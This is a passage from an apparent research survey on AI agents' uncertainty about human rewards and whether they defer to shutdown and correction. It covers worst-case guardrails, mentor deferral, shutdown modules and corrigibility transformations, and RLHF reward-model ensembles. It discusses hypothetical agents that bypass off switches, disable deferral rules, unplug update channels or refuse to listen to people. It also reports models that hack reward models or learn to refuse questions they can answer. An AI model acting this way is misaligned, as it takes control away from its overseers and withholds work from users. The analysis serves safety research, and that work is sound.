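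To learn what counts as low confidence, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a specified feature (the cup's height above the table, its distance from the person or its angle) once each time the arm carried a cup. They then calculated what the confidence would have been for robots whose models included different features. It was significantly higher when the model included the corrected feature. The robot could use these data to convert a confidence score into the probability that a correction concerned a feature in its model. It then scaled its learning by that probability, so it learned normally from corrections its model could explain and hardly at all from others.

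They tested this on 12 new participants with four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature that people were trying to correct.

| Measure | Robot knew the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired behaviour | No significant difference | Significantly lower with the new method (p = 0.001) |
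| Wandering of the learned weights | No significant difference | Significantly less with the new method (p = 0.0025) |

In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't find the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This fits the method, which stops the robot from learning something false but doesn't supply the missing feature.

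How a robot responds to a correction it can't explain matters as much as whether it detects one. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey. Bobu and colleagues (2020) suggest that a robot working jointly with a person might stop and ask for clarification, while one doing its own task near a person might dismiss the correction and continue. Dismissal may be reasonable for an accidental nudge to a cup, but it would be disastrous for a shutdown order, as with Carey's faulty robot, which also treats an order it can't explain as a mistake.

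### Misses and false alarms

The 2020 paper also extends the method to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model used speed, distance to the table and distance to the laptop as features, and the robot kept a joint belief about the weights on these features and its confidence in them.

| What people tried to do | Robot knew the feature? | What the robot inferred |
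|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, for 10 of the 12 people |
| Avoid their own body | No | Low confidence in every set of weights |
| Avoid their own body, from a different starting point | No | High confidence in avoiding the laptop for some demonstrations, low confidence for the rest |
| Keep the cup near the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all twelve |

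In the third row, the test failed to detect the missing hypothesis. From the new starting point, some paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot had a wrong explanation that fit well.

The fourth row is close to a false alarm. Under the robot's formula, the best path lowers the cup to table height at once and keeps it there. People lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot's list contained the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell a wrong list of reward functions from a wrong human model, so a low score doesn't show the designer which one to fix.

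### Asking for the missing feature

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a robot with low confidence that its existing features explain a person's correction asks the person to teach it a new one. To teach distance from a laptop, she places the arm directly above the laptop and moves it steadily away. Every position on this path should score higher than every later one, so a path with 21 recorded positions supplies 210 comparisons. A neural network learns a feature that fits these comparisons and gives similar values to the starts of different paths and similar values to their ends. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then returns to the original correction to learn the weight.

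This repairs an omission, which Bayes' rule can't do. In experiments with a physical arm, rewards learned this way generalised better than those from a neural network that had to learn the features and the reward together. The method assumes that the person knows which feature she was trying to correct. It also relies on the robot following a rule that its designer added and that doesn't come from the robot's current beliefs. A capable agent that chose every action using its existing candidate reward functions would have a reason to avoid being taught this way, just as Robbie has a reason to stop a designer from adding noise to its prior.

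*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related gap, in which the demonstrations provide little information about a listed feature. If a person is attending to a cup's angle, the angle should vary little between demonstrations. If the cup's distance from a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about the laptop. The robot compares the variation in each feature with simulations in which a demonstrator does or doesn't attend to that feature. It then names the doubtful features, for instance by saying it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and requests more demonstrations.

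In simulations, these requests generally led to better rewards than requests about randomly chosen features. Merker and colleagues also had 12 people teach a physical arm under three conditions.

| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Named the doubtful feature | +0.021 |
| Showed what it had learned so far | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

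The gain depended on how the robot used the answers. After naming a feature, the robot could assume that people had attended to it, so it gave the new demonstrations more weight on that feature. Without this weighting, the change was −0.017 even when the robot named the feature. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could find that feature by itself with real people.

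The method also starts from a given list of features. In some of the simulations, a language model removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task. The robot can ask about any feature left on the list, but it would never ask about distance to people if that feature were missing.

### A wrong reward function that predicts well

All the tests for a missing feature look for behaviour that the agent's candidate reward functions predict badly, so they can't detect a wrong reward function that has predicted well so far.

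Robbie wrongly inferred that Harriet was thrifty because the cheap hotels happened to be quiet, and she chose them more often than it expected. If Robbie also estimated its confidence, it would conclude that she was thrifty and more consistent than it had thought. The thrifty hypothesis would then predict her bookings exactly, and Robbie would be even more confident when it booked the room beside the railway.

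Bobu and colleagues recommend more data and more varied data, since a wrong explanation is less likely to fit many different situations. A single trip on which the cheap hotel was noisy could have given Robbie a warning. But Robbie can't deliberately look for trips that vary in noise if it has no notion of noise. It has to come across such a trip by chance, or someone who already suspects the gap has to arrange one.

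Broadening the prior makes an omission less likely, but it also makes any remaining omission harder for a test to detect. As Bobu and colleagues point out, a richer set of candidates is more likely to contain a wrong one that explains whatever the person does.

These tests also fail to detect when the true reward function has too little weight. A test that flags a problem only when every candidate fits badly will miss this case, because one candidate fits well, however improbable the agent thinks it is. The version of Robbie that gave odds of a million to one against Harriet being a light sleeper included the true reward function among its candidates, so it would pass such a test and still buy her the flat above the nightclub.

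## Guarantees that ask less of the prior

Robbie puts the odds against Harriet being a light sleeper at a million to one. It buys the flat because it averages over candidate reward functions, and one with so little weight hardly affects the average. A designer who can't improve the prior could change this decision rule instead. Some proposals have the agent reject any action that is unacceptable under any plausible candidate, so a small weight on the true reward function is enough to rule out a harmful action. Others try to keep the agent's response to an off switch from depending on its beliefs about the human's reward function.

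### Giving plausible candidates a veto

Bengio and colleagues explain their bounds on harm with a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority can overrule that member. If it adopts the highest probability of harm that any member forecasts, it never underestimates the risk, but one member with a far-fetched theory can block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore exclude theories that the evidence has made sufficiently implausible.

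Their rule ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. A guardrail then blocks an action if any theory on this shortlist puts the probability of harm above a chosen limit. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory, and δ the chance of failure that the designer will tolerate. If

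α < δ × w,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the shortlist forever. The highest forecast on the shortlist is then never below the true probability of harm. The proof uses their earlier result that, with the same probability, the posterior weight of the truth never falls below δ × w. That is more than α, and the combined probabilities can't exceed 1, so the truth always qualifies.

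In the flat example, w is one in a million, so keeping the chance of failure to 5 per cent requires α to be below 5 in 100 million. After ten trips, Robbie puts the probability that Harriet is a light sleeper at 1 in 368,000. That candidate is easily on the shortlist, and it blocks the purchase long before the 138 trips Robbie would need to reach even odds.

The veto also works when Robbie can't learn what Harriet wants. Robbie could never tell from her bookings whether she liked the square or was a light sleeper who underestimated the noise. If the second explanation keeps its weight of 10 per cent, it stays on the shortlist and Robbie never books the square. But if Harriet does like lively places, she misses out on a stay worth 20 on every trip, and her bookings never lift the veto.

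A low α also allows many wrong theories to block an action. If the leading theory has a probability of 1/2, the shortlist can hold about 100 theories when α is 0.005, and about 10 million when α is 5 in 100 million. To choose α, the designer also needs a lower bound on w, which is hard to judge for a reward function that nobody has thought of.

If w is zero, no positive α meets the condition. A wrong candidate may still block a harmful action by luck. For example, when Robbie thought Harriet was either thrifty or sociable, the sociable candidate would have blocked the room beside the railway. But neither candidate would block a cheap room above a bar on the square, so Robbie could book it however small α was.

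### What the veto costs

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions, up to 25 times per episode. Each action had some of ten features, and its average reward was the number of those features that appeared on a hidden list. The agent started with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists. Any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety.

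Over 10,000 episodes, explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the agent could do almost anything. An α close to 0 blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. For values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged over the theories. Since w was 1/1,024, a 5 per cent chance of failure would require α to be below about 1 in 20,000, where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The list of theories always included the true one, so the experiment measured how much reward the agent lost to caution, but not what happens when the true theory is missing.

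The limit also applies to each action separately. If every action had a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, 93 per cent of 25-step episodes would end in an explosion. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to reduce excessive caution and how to compute the shortlist efficiently. They also warn that an agent might learn to exploit errors in a neural network's estimate of the risk.

Two papers on causal models use a similar rule. *CIVeX* (2026) lets a language agent carry out an operation only if it looks beneficial under every candidate map of causes and effects, and assumes that the true map is among them. In *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026), the chance of acting without doing any good is at most the chance that the true map is no longer among the candidates. Both papers point out that this bound does not limit the share of approved actions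 that are harmful. If the bound is 1 per cent and the rule approves only 2 per cent of proposals, half of the approved actions could do harm.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a trained system that could act as such a guardrail. It learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. They argue that training is therefore unlikely to produce a predictor that hides harm. But they define safety relative to the posterior, and they acknowledge that a bad prior can make the posterior wrong.

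### Leaving new things to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can reject a plan on the basis of a single world model. The agent observes its rewards directly, so its prior covers ways the world might work instead of human reward functions. The danger is that it could earn high reward by doing something terrible that nobody thought to forbid.

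At each step, the agent collects its most probable world-models until their combined posterior probability reaches β, then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across those models. It lets a trusted mentor act instead if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, or if the mentor would do clearly better according to a world-model and a model of the mentor drawn at random from the agent's beliefs.

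Let E be any event that isn't too complex for the agent's models to recognise. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes E for the first time, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world-model. The proof imagines a twin of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before E can count against the twin, so its probability stays at a fixed multiple c of the true model's. As long as the twin is among the models the agent considers, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or leaves the choice to the mentor. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used a similar belief to stop an agent from exploring, but here the belief is what makes the agent safe.

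If w and c are both 1 per cent, keeping the chance of failure to 1 per cent requires a β of 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make the first N decisions and then using the posterior as the new prior. If this raised w to 90 per cent, a β of about 0.9999 would be enough. However, mentoring cannot raise w if it starts at zero.

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. The safety result covers only events that have never happened before. It could rule out Robbie buying Harriet's first flat, but not booking a noisy hotel if she has already stayed in one. It also requires a mentor who wouldn't cause the catastrophe. In general, nobody can compute what the agent would do.

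*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reaches a similar result more simply. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also believes that a reward of −L is possible. Once it has been getting high rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A separate rule gives control to a mentor whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or lower. If L is 1,000 and the best alternative outcome is worth 1, a 0.2 per cent chance of −L is enough to trigger the rule. The mentor only has to know a safe action and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. The agent's prior must still give the true environment positive weight.

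A real system could only approximate these beliefs. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that if the designer raises the threshold by (L + 1) × b, where b bounds the approximation error, an approximate agent will defer whenever the exact one would. But if L is 1,000 and b is only 0.002, the threshold rises from −1 to about 1, the highest value possible, so the agent always defers.

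### Planning for the worst reward function

*Inverse Reward Design* applies worst-case planning to reward functions written by a human designer. Its robot assumes that the designer's function produced good behaviour in the places she had in mind. If none of those places contained lava, a function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignored it, so the robot considers both plausible. It samples reward functions from its posterior and takes the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

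In simulations, the training maps had no lava and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Even when it had to work from 50 raw measurements per square instead of a lava detector, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the designer's function literally. All methods did much worse when the designer's function relied on a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as a target. The labels were also a non-linear function of the raw measurements, which made it harder for the cautious robot to infer a reward function that fitted the behaviour and how uncertain to be about it.

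Worst-case planning makes the robot's decision depend on where each reward function puts its zero, which doesn't matter when the robot averages over reward functions. Suppose Robbie has two candidate reward functions for Harriet. One values hotel A at 10 and hotel B at 6, and the other values them at 2 and 4. The worst cases are 2 for A and 4 for B, so Robbie books B. Adding 10 to both values in the second candidate doesn't change which hotel it ranks higher, but the worst cases are now 10 for A and 6 for B, so Robbie books A. The designer therefore has to fix a common reference point for the candidates. In the paper's tests, assigning zero reward to the average behaviour from training worked best, but the researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

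The method still requires the prior to give weight to the true reward function or a reasonable approximation of it. The researchers note that if the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue colour values, probably none of the reward functions it could consider would represent the true one well. The robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

### A shutdown module that ignores the prior

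Carey wants a shutdown mechanism that works even if the agent's prior, reward function and list of actions all contain serious errors. A small module, simple enough for people to verify rigorously, would detect shutdown commands and override the rest of the system. In the sign-error game, hard-coded obedience was worth 0.9 on average, unless the faulty robot could bypass the button.

The faulty robot assigns continuing an expected value of 28 and estimates about a 0.005 chance that the human will press the button by mistake. It therefore estimates that passing the button lowers its expected value by 0.005 × 28 = 0.14, so it will take any detour that lowers it by less than that.

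Carey therefore also requires that the agent have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Adjusting the agent's reward so that it is always indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative would not be enough, because nothing would then determine which it chose. If the designer lets the human settle every tie, the human ends up making every decision wherever the button works. Carey thinks a suitable design is feasible within the assistance-game framework but doesn't provide one.

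### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi gives the agent a reason to wait that doesn't depend on what it believes about the task. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five scores for deference, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are set so that doing better on a lower-ranked score can't compensate for breaking a higher-ranked rule.

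Suppose the weights are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.01, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting without permission scores −1, so waiting gains 2 × 4 = 8 over acting. By Nayebi's calculation, the other scores can favour acting by at most 2 × 2 + 1 + 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 5.2. The agent therefore waits, with a margin of 2.8, however sure it is that the human would approve. An error in its reward prior can affect only the task score, which contributes at most 0.2. Theorem 1 shows that the agent defers in the off-switch game even if the human makes mistakes or has different information from the agent.

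Theorem 2 allows for errors in learning these scores. The probability that the agent acts without permission, switches itself off, lies or has an effect that the fourth score penalises is at most

C × (control error + 4 × model error).

The control error is how far the agent falls short of the best it could do under the intended utility. The model error is the largest gap between the learned utility and the intended one. C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins. If every effect that the fourth score penalises lowers that score by at least half a point, the margins here are 2.8, 2.8 and 0.3, so C is about 4. With both errors at 0.001, the probability of failure is at most 2 per cent.

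Nayebi describes the result as holding for scores learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem's model error is the maximum over all possible histories. A learned score can be accurate on average and still badly wrong in a rare situation. In this example, a model error of 0.07 in one possible history would raise the bound above 1, where it guarantees nothing.

Theorem 3, the version for many steps, needs much larger margins. If the agent values each step γ times as much as the one before, each margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the size of its largest payoff. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, while that sum is more than four times the fourth weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent cares very little about the future.

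Deference also isn't enough to make the agent useful. To show that people benefit, Nayebi assumes that shutting down is harmless on average and that the human always switches the agent off when she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown. If she doesn't know that the hotel is noisy, Robbie can propose it, wait for her answer and get her permission.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

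*Corrigibility Transformation* starts from any goal, right or wrong, and changes the agent's incentives to discourage it from resisting updates. The designer first lets the agent reject updates without penalty, so it has no reason to give up reward to block them some other way. The reward for each action is then the value the agent would expect under the original goal if it rejected updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. The agent maximises only this immediate reward.

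Suppose Robbie expects a reward of 10 from its work if nobody changes its goal and 3 if it accepts an update. Unplugging the update channel reduces its reward by 1, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Robbie's choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work and reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept updates | 3 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the channel and reject updates | 9 | 9 |
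| Unplug the channel and accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

Robbie now prefers to work and accept updates. The estimate of 10 could be completely wrong, but it appears in both of the first two rows, so the bonus still determines which one Robbie prefers. The paper proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't value preventing updates for its own sake, and that it doesn't reduce performance if the world responds to the agent the same way whatever the agent's goal is. In a simulated grid with both authorised and unauthorised shutdown signals, agents trained this way usually disabled only the unauthorised ones. Agents trained by the other methods, including one hard-coded to accept authorised updates, almost never did so.

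According to the paper, designers should make sure that disrupting the update channel leaves the agent worse off. Carey's example of an agent that reuses the parts of its button shows why. If Robbie could gain 0.05 by unplugging the channel and using its parts, the choice to unplug the channel and accept updates would earn 10.15, more than any other choice. Nobody could then send Robbie an update, but it would still count as corrigible under the paper's definition, because it would have unplugged the channel to get the parts and not to avoid updates.

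The method also assumes that training gives the agent the transformed goal. It does not protect against harm that happens before anyone sends an update, or when people don't know what to change.

### When caution makes an agent refuse to listen

The off-switch theorem relies on free information never having negative expected value, but this may not hold for agents averse to risk or to ambiguity (not having enough information to assign precise probabilities). Neth points out that such agents sometimes prefer not to learn, because they give extra weight to the possibility that the evidence is misleading.

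Suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth 20 or −10 to Harriet, so booking it has an expected value of 5. Robbie assumes her answers are either always right or always wrong. If they are right, asking and doing what she says is worth 10 on average. If they are wrong, it is worth −5, because she approves the hotel only when it is bad. Booking without asking is worth 5 either way, so Robbie books without asking if it picks the option with the better worst case. But if it maximizes expected value and is 80 per cent sure her answers are right, it expects 7 from asking, so it asks.

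The cautious Robbie does better in the worst case by not listening to Harriet's answer before deciding. Whatever she says, one of the two possibilities implies that the hotel is worth −10, so if it listened, Robbie would drop the plan and get 0.

This is a problem for designers who want a cautious agent to defer because it values what people can tell it. Cohen and Hutter's agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent instead have separate rules for when to call the mentor. A capable agent, like Carey's robot at the button, might have a reason to disable such a rule. Cohen and Hutter partly address this risk by proving that, with high probability, an unprecedented event is never useful by the agent's worst-case estimate. Disabling the mentor for the first time would usually be such an event, but the proof again requires the true world-model to have positive weight.

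Neth adds that even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can have reason to refuse free information if it assigns any probability to failing to update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally very hard, so an advanced agent would probably realise that it might fail.

### Can any proposal escape Neth's dilemma?

Neth concludes that anyone who wants to prove that AI agents will defer faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, support interesting guarantees but may apply to few real agents, while weak assumptions apply to many agents but don't guarantee much. Neth allows that some assumptions might support interesting guarantees and still apply to many agents, but thinks people know too little about future agents to count on finding them.

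The worst-case proposals weaken the strong assumption that the prior matches the facts, requiring only that it give the truth more than some known minimum weight. They therefore help when the prior underweights the truth, but not when it omits it. They also need a nearly exact posterior over a huge number of theories, which few real systems could compute.

Nayebi's ranked objectives and the corrigibility transformation don't need a correct reward prior for deference, so they can also handle a prior that omits the true reward function. But they assume that the agent has the objective its designer intended, which is also a strong assumption. Designers can at least test parts of it by checking whether the agent stops when asked, although such tests would miss failures in situations nobody tried. They can't check how much weight the prior gives to a reward function nobody has thought of.

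Carey's module requires the weakest assumptions about the agent's beliefs, provided the agent can't bypass it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests defining the problem relative to specified circumstances. A guarantee limited to cases where the agent can't reach its own switch would nearly avoid the dilemma, but there will be fewer such cases as agents become more capable.

A designer could also combine proposals that fail in different ways. *Corrigibility Transformation* suggests that Cohen and Hutter's work could limit the harm an agent does before anyone updates it. Pessimism might lead the agent to leave unprecedented actions to its mentor, and a transformed goal would let people correct mistakes it had already begun to repeat. Nobody has yet proved that one agent can have both properties, and the pessimism would still depend on the prior.

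## Reward uncertainty in trained systems

The agents in the theorems start with a prior, which is a list of reward functions with a weight for each. Developers of language models don't write one down. The nearest thing to a prior in a language model comes from the neural network's design, training text and random initialization.

### Reward models

The standard way to teach a language model what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. The training assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

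P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

This is the noisily rational human model with β set to 1. If one answer scores 2 points higher than the other, it should win about 88 per cent of comparisons. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

An ordinary reward model is a single function, so it contains no uncertainty that could give a machine a reason to wait for a human. Something like a prior still affects its scores, because the comparisons it is trained on cover only a tiny share of possible answers, and the network's design and earlier training influence how it scores the rest.

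Even a large network that can represent a very wide range of functions of text can be unable to represent the true reward function, because a reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the answer. If Harriet asks for a hotel without mentioning that she sleeps badly, the model has to give a recommendation the same score for her as for somebody who sends the same prompt and doesn't mind noise.

### Ensembles as a rough posterior

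Researchers often train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and treat the spread of their scores as a rough posterior. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how well this works. For each network size, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, for a total of 25 per size.

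The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on new comparisons like those in the training data. At the largest model size, accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. The training comparisons had left much of the reward function undetermined, and an ensemble captures some of that uncertainty.

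Averaging five reward models also improved the choice of summaries. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the language model's ordinary output in 85.3 per cent of cases when the summary was chosen with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with five that shared their pretraining, and 90 per cent with five that were pretrained separately.

Ensembles of reward models reduced but did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward model to get high scores. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of a chat assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training comparisons. Summaries doubled in length, but when the aim was factual accuracy, they became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a vague summary is harder to contradict.

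The ensemble's members all rated these changes as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the line between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards unfamiliar answers, where every member can be wrong in the same direction.

### When every member shares the error

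If every member of an ensemble overrates lists, their average does too, and so does the most cautious member. Robbie was in much the same position when none of its candidates took noise into account.

The match isn't exact, because the network could represent a reward function that is neutral about lists and could learn one from new comparisons. The ensemble may have missed a reward function that a proper posterior would include. Even with a correct posterior, five independent draws would all miss a candidate with 10 per cent weight 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A small ensemble can therefore omit a reward function that would otherwise only be underweighted.

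The errors of real ensemble members aren't independent either. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 2, and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The spread between members reflects only the error they don't share, so its standard deviation is only about 0.6. The error of a five-member average still has a standard deviation of about 1.9. If the average score for an action is 1 and errors are normally distributed, an agent that used the spread as its uncertainty would estimate L, the expected loss from the bad cases, at about 0.015. The correct figure is about 0.37, so the agent would greatly undervalue asking.

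Adding more members would barely help, since the error of the average can't fall below about 1.9. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that adding correlated judges increases the number of votes more than the amount of information.

Nor does it help to combine the scores more cautiously. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are versions of one formula:

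combined score = −t × ln( average of exp(−r/t) ).

The number t sets the degree of caution. When t is very large, the formula gives the mean of the members' scores, and as t approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2t. The table applies these rules to an ensemble of ten members, with t set to 1 in the rules that use it.

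| Rule | Eight members give 2, two give −2 | All ten give 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 2 |
| Mean minus variance/2t | −0.08 | 2 |
| Full formula | −0.46 | 2 |
| Lowest score | −2 | 2 |

Caution has a large effect when two ensemble members give a low score, but none when no member does. Hahami and colleagues note that the cautious score is only as informative as the posterior behind it, and that the variance is hard to estimate from a few members. With five members, the typical error is about 71 per cent of the true variance.

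Later experiments show the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using scores from several evaluator models. The model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the evaluators' combined score kept rising. The model had learned templates of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed.

A shared error can also make a trained model too reluctant to answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), the judges only partly doubted certain kinds of correct answer, but the trained model learned to consistently refuse questions of that kind, even when it knew the answer. Using a jury of judges did not remove the problem.

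### Explicit priors over a network's weights

Some reward models have an explicit prior. A common design adds a final layer to a trained language model. The language model represents each prompt and answer as a list of numbers z, and the final layer computes the reward as θ · z. The designer puts a normal prior on the weights θ and approximates the posterior after the comparisons. Milli and colleagues used the same formula for their robots, but with features listed by a designer instead of learned by a network.

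The posterior stays wide in any direction of z in which the compared answers never differed. For example, if z records whether an answer is a list, and every comparison was between two lists or two non-lists, the posterior stays wide on the value of being a list. An ensemble whose members all extrapolate alike would not show this uncertainty. But if the language model gives two answers the same z, every reward function in the posterior scores them equally. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) puts its posterior over a final layer of about 512 parameters and treats the rest of the network as fixed, so the posterior leaves out any uncertainty about whether the features are right.

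*RewardUQ* (2026) compared this design with two kinds of ensemble and with a method that randomly disables parts of the network. The tests used three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian layer performed best in most settings but lost to an ensemble on one of the datasets. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The gains from size shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence in larger models.

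The researchers examined calibration in detail for two reward models, whose predicted preference rates were within 0.1 of the actual rates on average. But they measured this on a fixed benchmark and did not train a language model against any of the reward models. Good calibration may not hold under reinforcement learning, which produces answers unlike those in the benchmark.

Some evidence suggests that reward uncertainty helps in practice. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reports that earlier Bayesian reward models reduced over-optimisation when a system picked the best of several answers. As of late 2026, though, neither ensembles nor Bayesian layers are a general fix for an error that all the plausible reward models share.

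The priors are also largely a matter of convenience. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) points out that beliefs about the world are nearly impossible to translate into a prior over a network's weights, so researchers usually pick a normal distribution. The paper studied agents that learn to predict future reward in simple video games. In theory, the exact posterior should work best, but the agents scored higher when the researchers sharpened it, making them more certain than Bayes' rule allows. A prior with heavier tails improved performance, and one learned from other games improved it further.

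These agents could see their rewards, so the study doesn't concern human preferences. It does suggest a risk for reward-uncertain agents. If a convenient but wrong prior hurts performance, developers may respond by reducing the agent's uncertainty, which would also reduce its reason to defer.

### Do these results test the theorems?

Experiments on language models trained with reward models don't test the off-switch theorem directly. A reward model scores answers but takes no actions. The language model trained on those scores doesn't hold an explicit distribution over reward functions or compare the value of waiting with the value of acting. When it fills its answers with lists, that doesn't show whether an exact Bayesian agent would accept shutdown.

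The results bear on whether designers can supply the beliefs the theorems assume. Developers have used tens of thousands of comparisons and some of the best available approximations to a posterior, and still missed errors that researchers could identify from the outputs. The models in the 2023 experiments were small by current standards, but the 2026 results give little reason to think shared errors have gone away.

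### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained a system that is much closer to the theory. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both receive a reward of 1 for each block placed or removed correctly and −1 for each placed or removed incorrectly. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

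The goals are houses that people built for an earlier study, which the researchers divided into training and test houses. The assistant's neural network predicts the probability of each block type at each position, given everything that has happened so far. It also predicts the person's next action, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan. The assistant's prior is therefore its prediction before the person acts, which it learned from the training houses.

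The network gives every block type some probability at every position, so it doesn't rule out any arrangement of blocks. It may still give an unusual building far too little weight. No reward function in the game can express a preference about anything other than the finished arrangement, such as a player's preference for building the roof herself.

With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only about 3 per cent. Sixteen people then each built a house alone and with each of three helpers, and rated the helpers on a five-point scale of helpfulness. The new assistant scored 3.1 on average, the imitating one 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. Participants were impressed by how the new assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks,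 it removed other wrong blocks too.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested wrong human models by training assistants with eight different simulated people and trying each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with near-optimal players did worst. They did not run a comparable test of a wrong goal distribution. The test houses, including those in the study with people, were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. A direct test would ask the assistant to help build something like a bridge or a ship.

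The part of the network that predicts the goal tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers added a penalty for departing from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the building work fell from about 25 to 18 per cent, although the margins of error overlap.

The game is also a weak test of deference, because it has no off switch and anyone can undo a mistake by breaking a block. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models by collecting descriptions of many tasks and using one language model to play the person and another to judge whether the task is done. These tasks would then serve as the prior, and any blind spot in the judge would become part of the reward function.

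### Algorithms with a weak prior or none

The one-round algorithm of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac starts from a prior that the designer supplies. They varied this prior, so they tested what happens when the true goal has too little weight. In their block-building task, if the ordinary robot starts with a probability below 1/3 on the first shape, it builds the second whatever the human does.

Their own robot assumes that the human chooses blocks partly to inform it. If she wants the second shape, she can place a block on top or on the side. Placing it on top is slightly better because a block on the side leaves the robot a little doubt about her goal. The robot can therefore read a block on the side as a request for the first shape. If she is precise enough, this works from any starting probability above zero. But a person who makes mistakes may not respond to such a slight advantage. The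 task had only two goals and the prior included both, so it didn't test what happens when the prior omits a goal.

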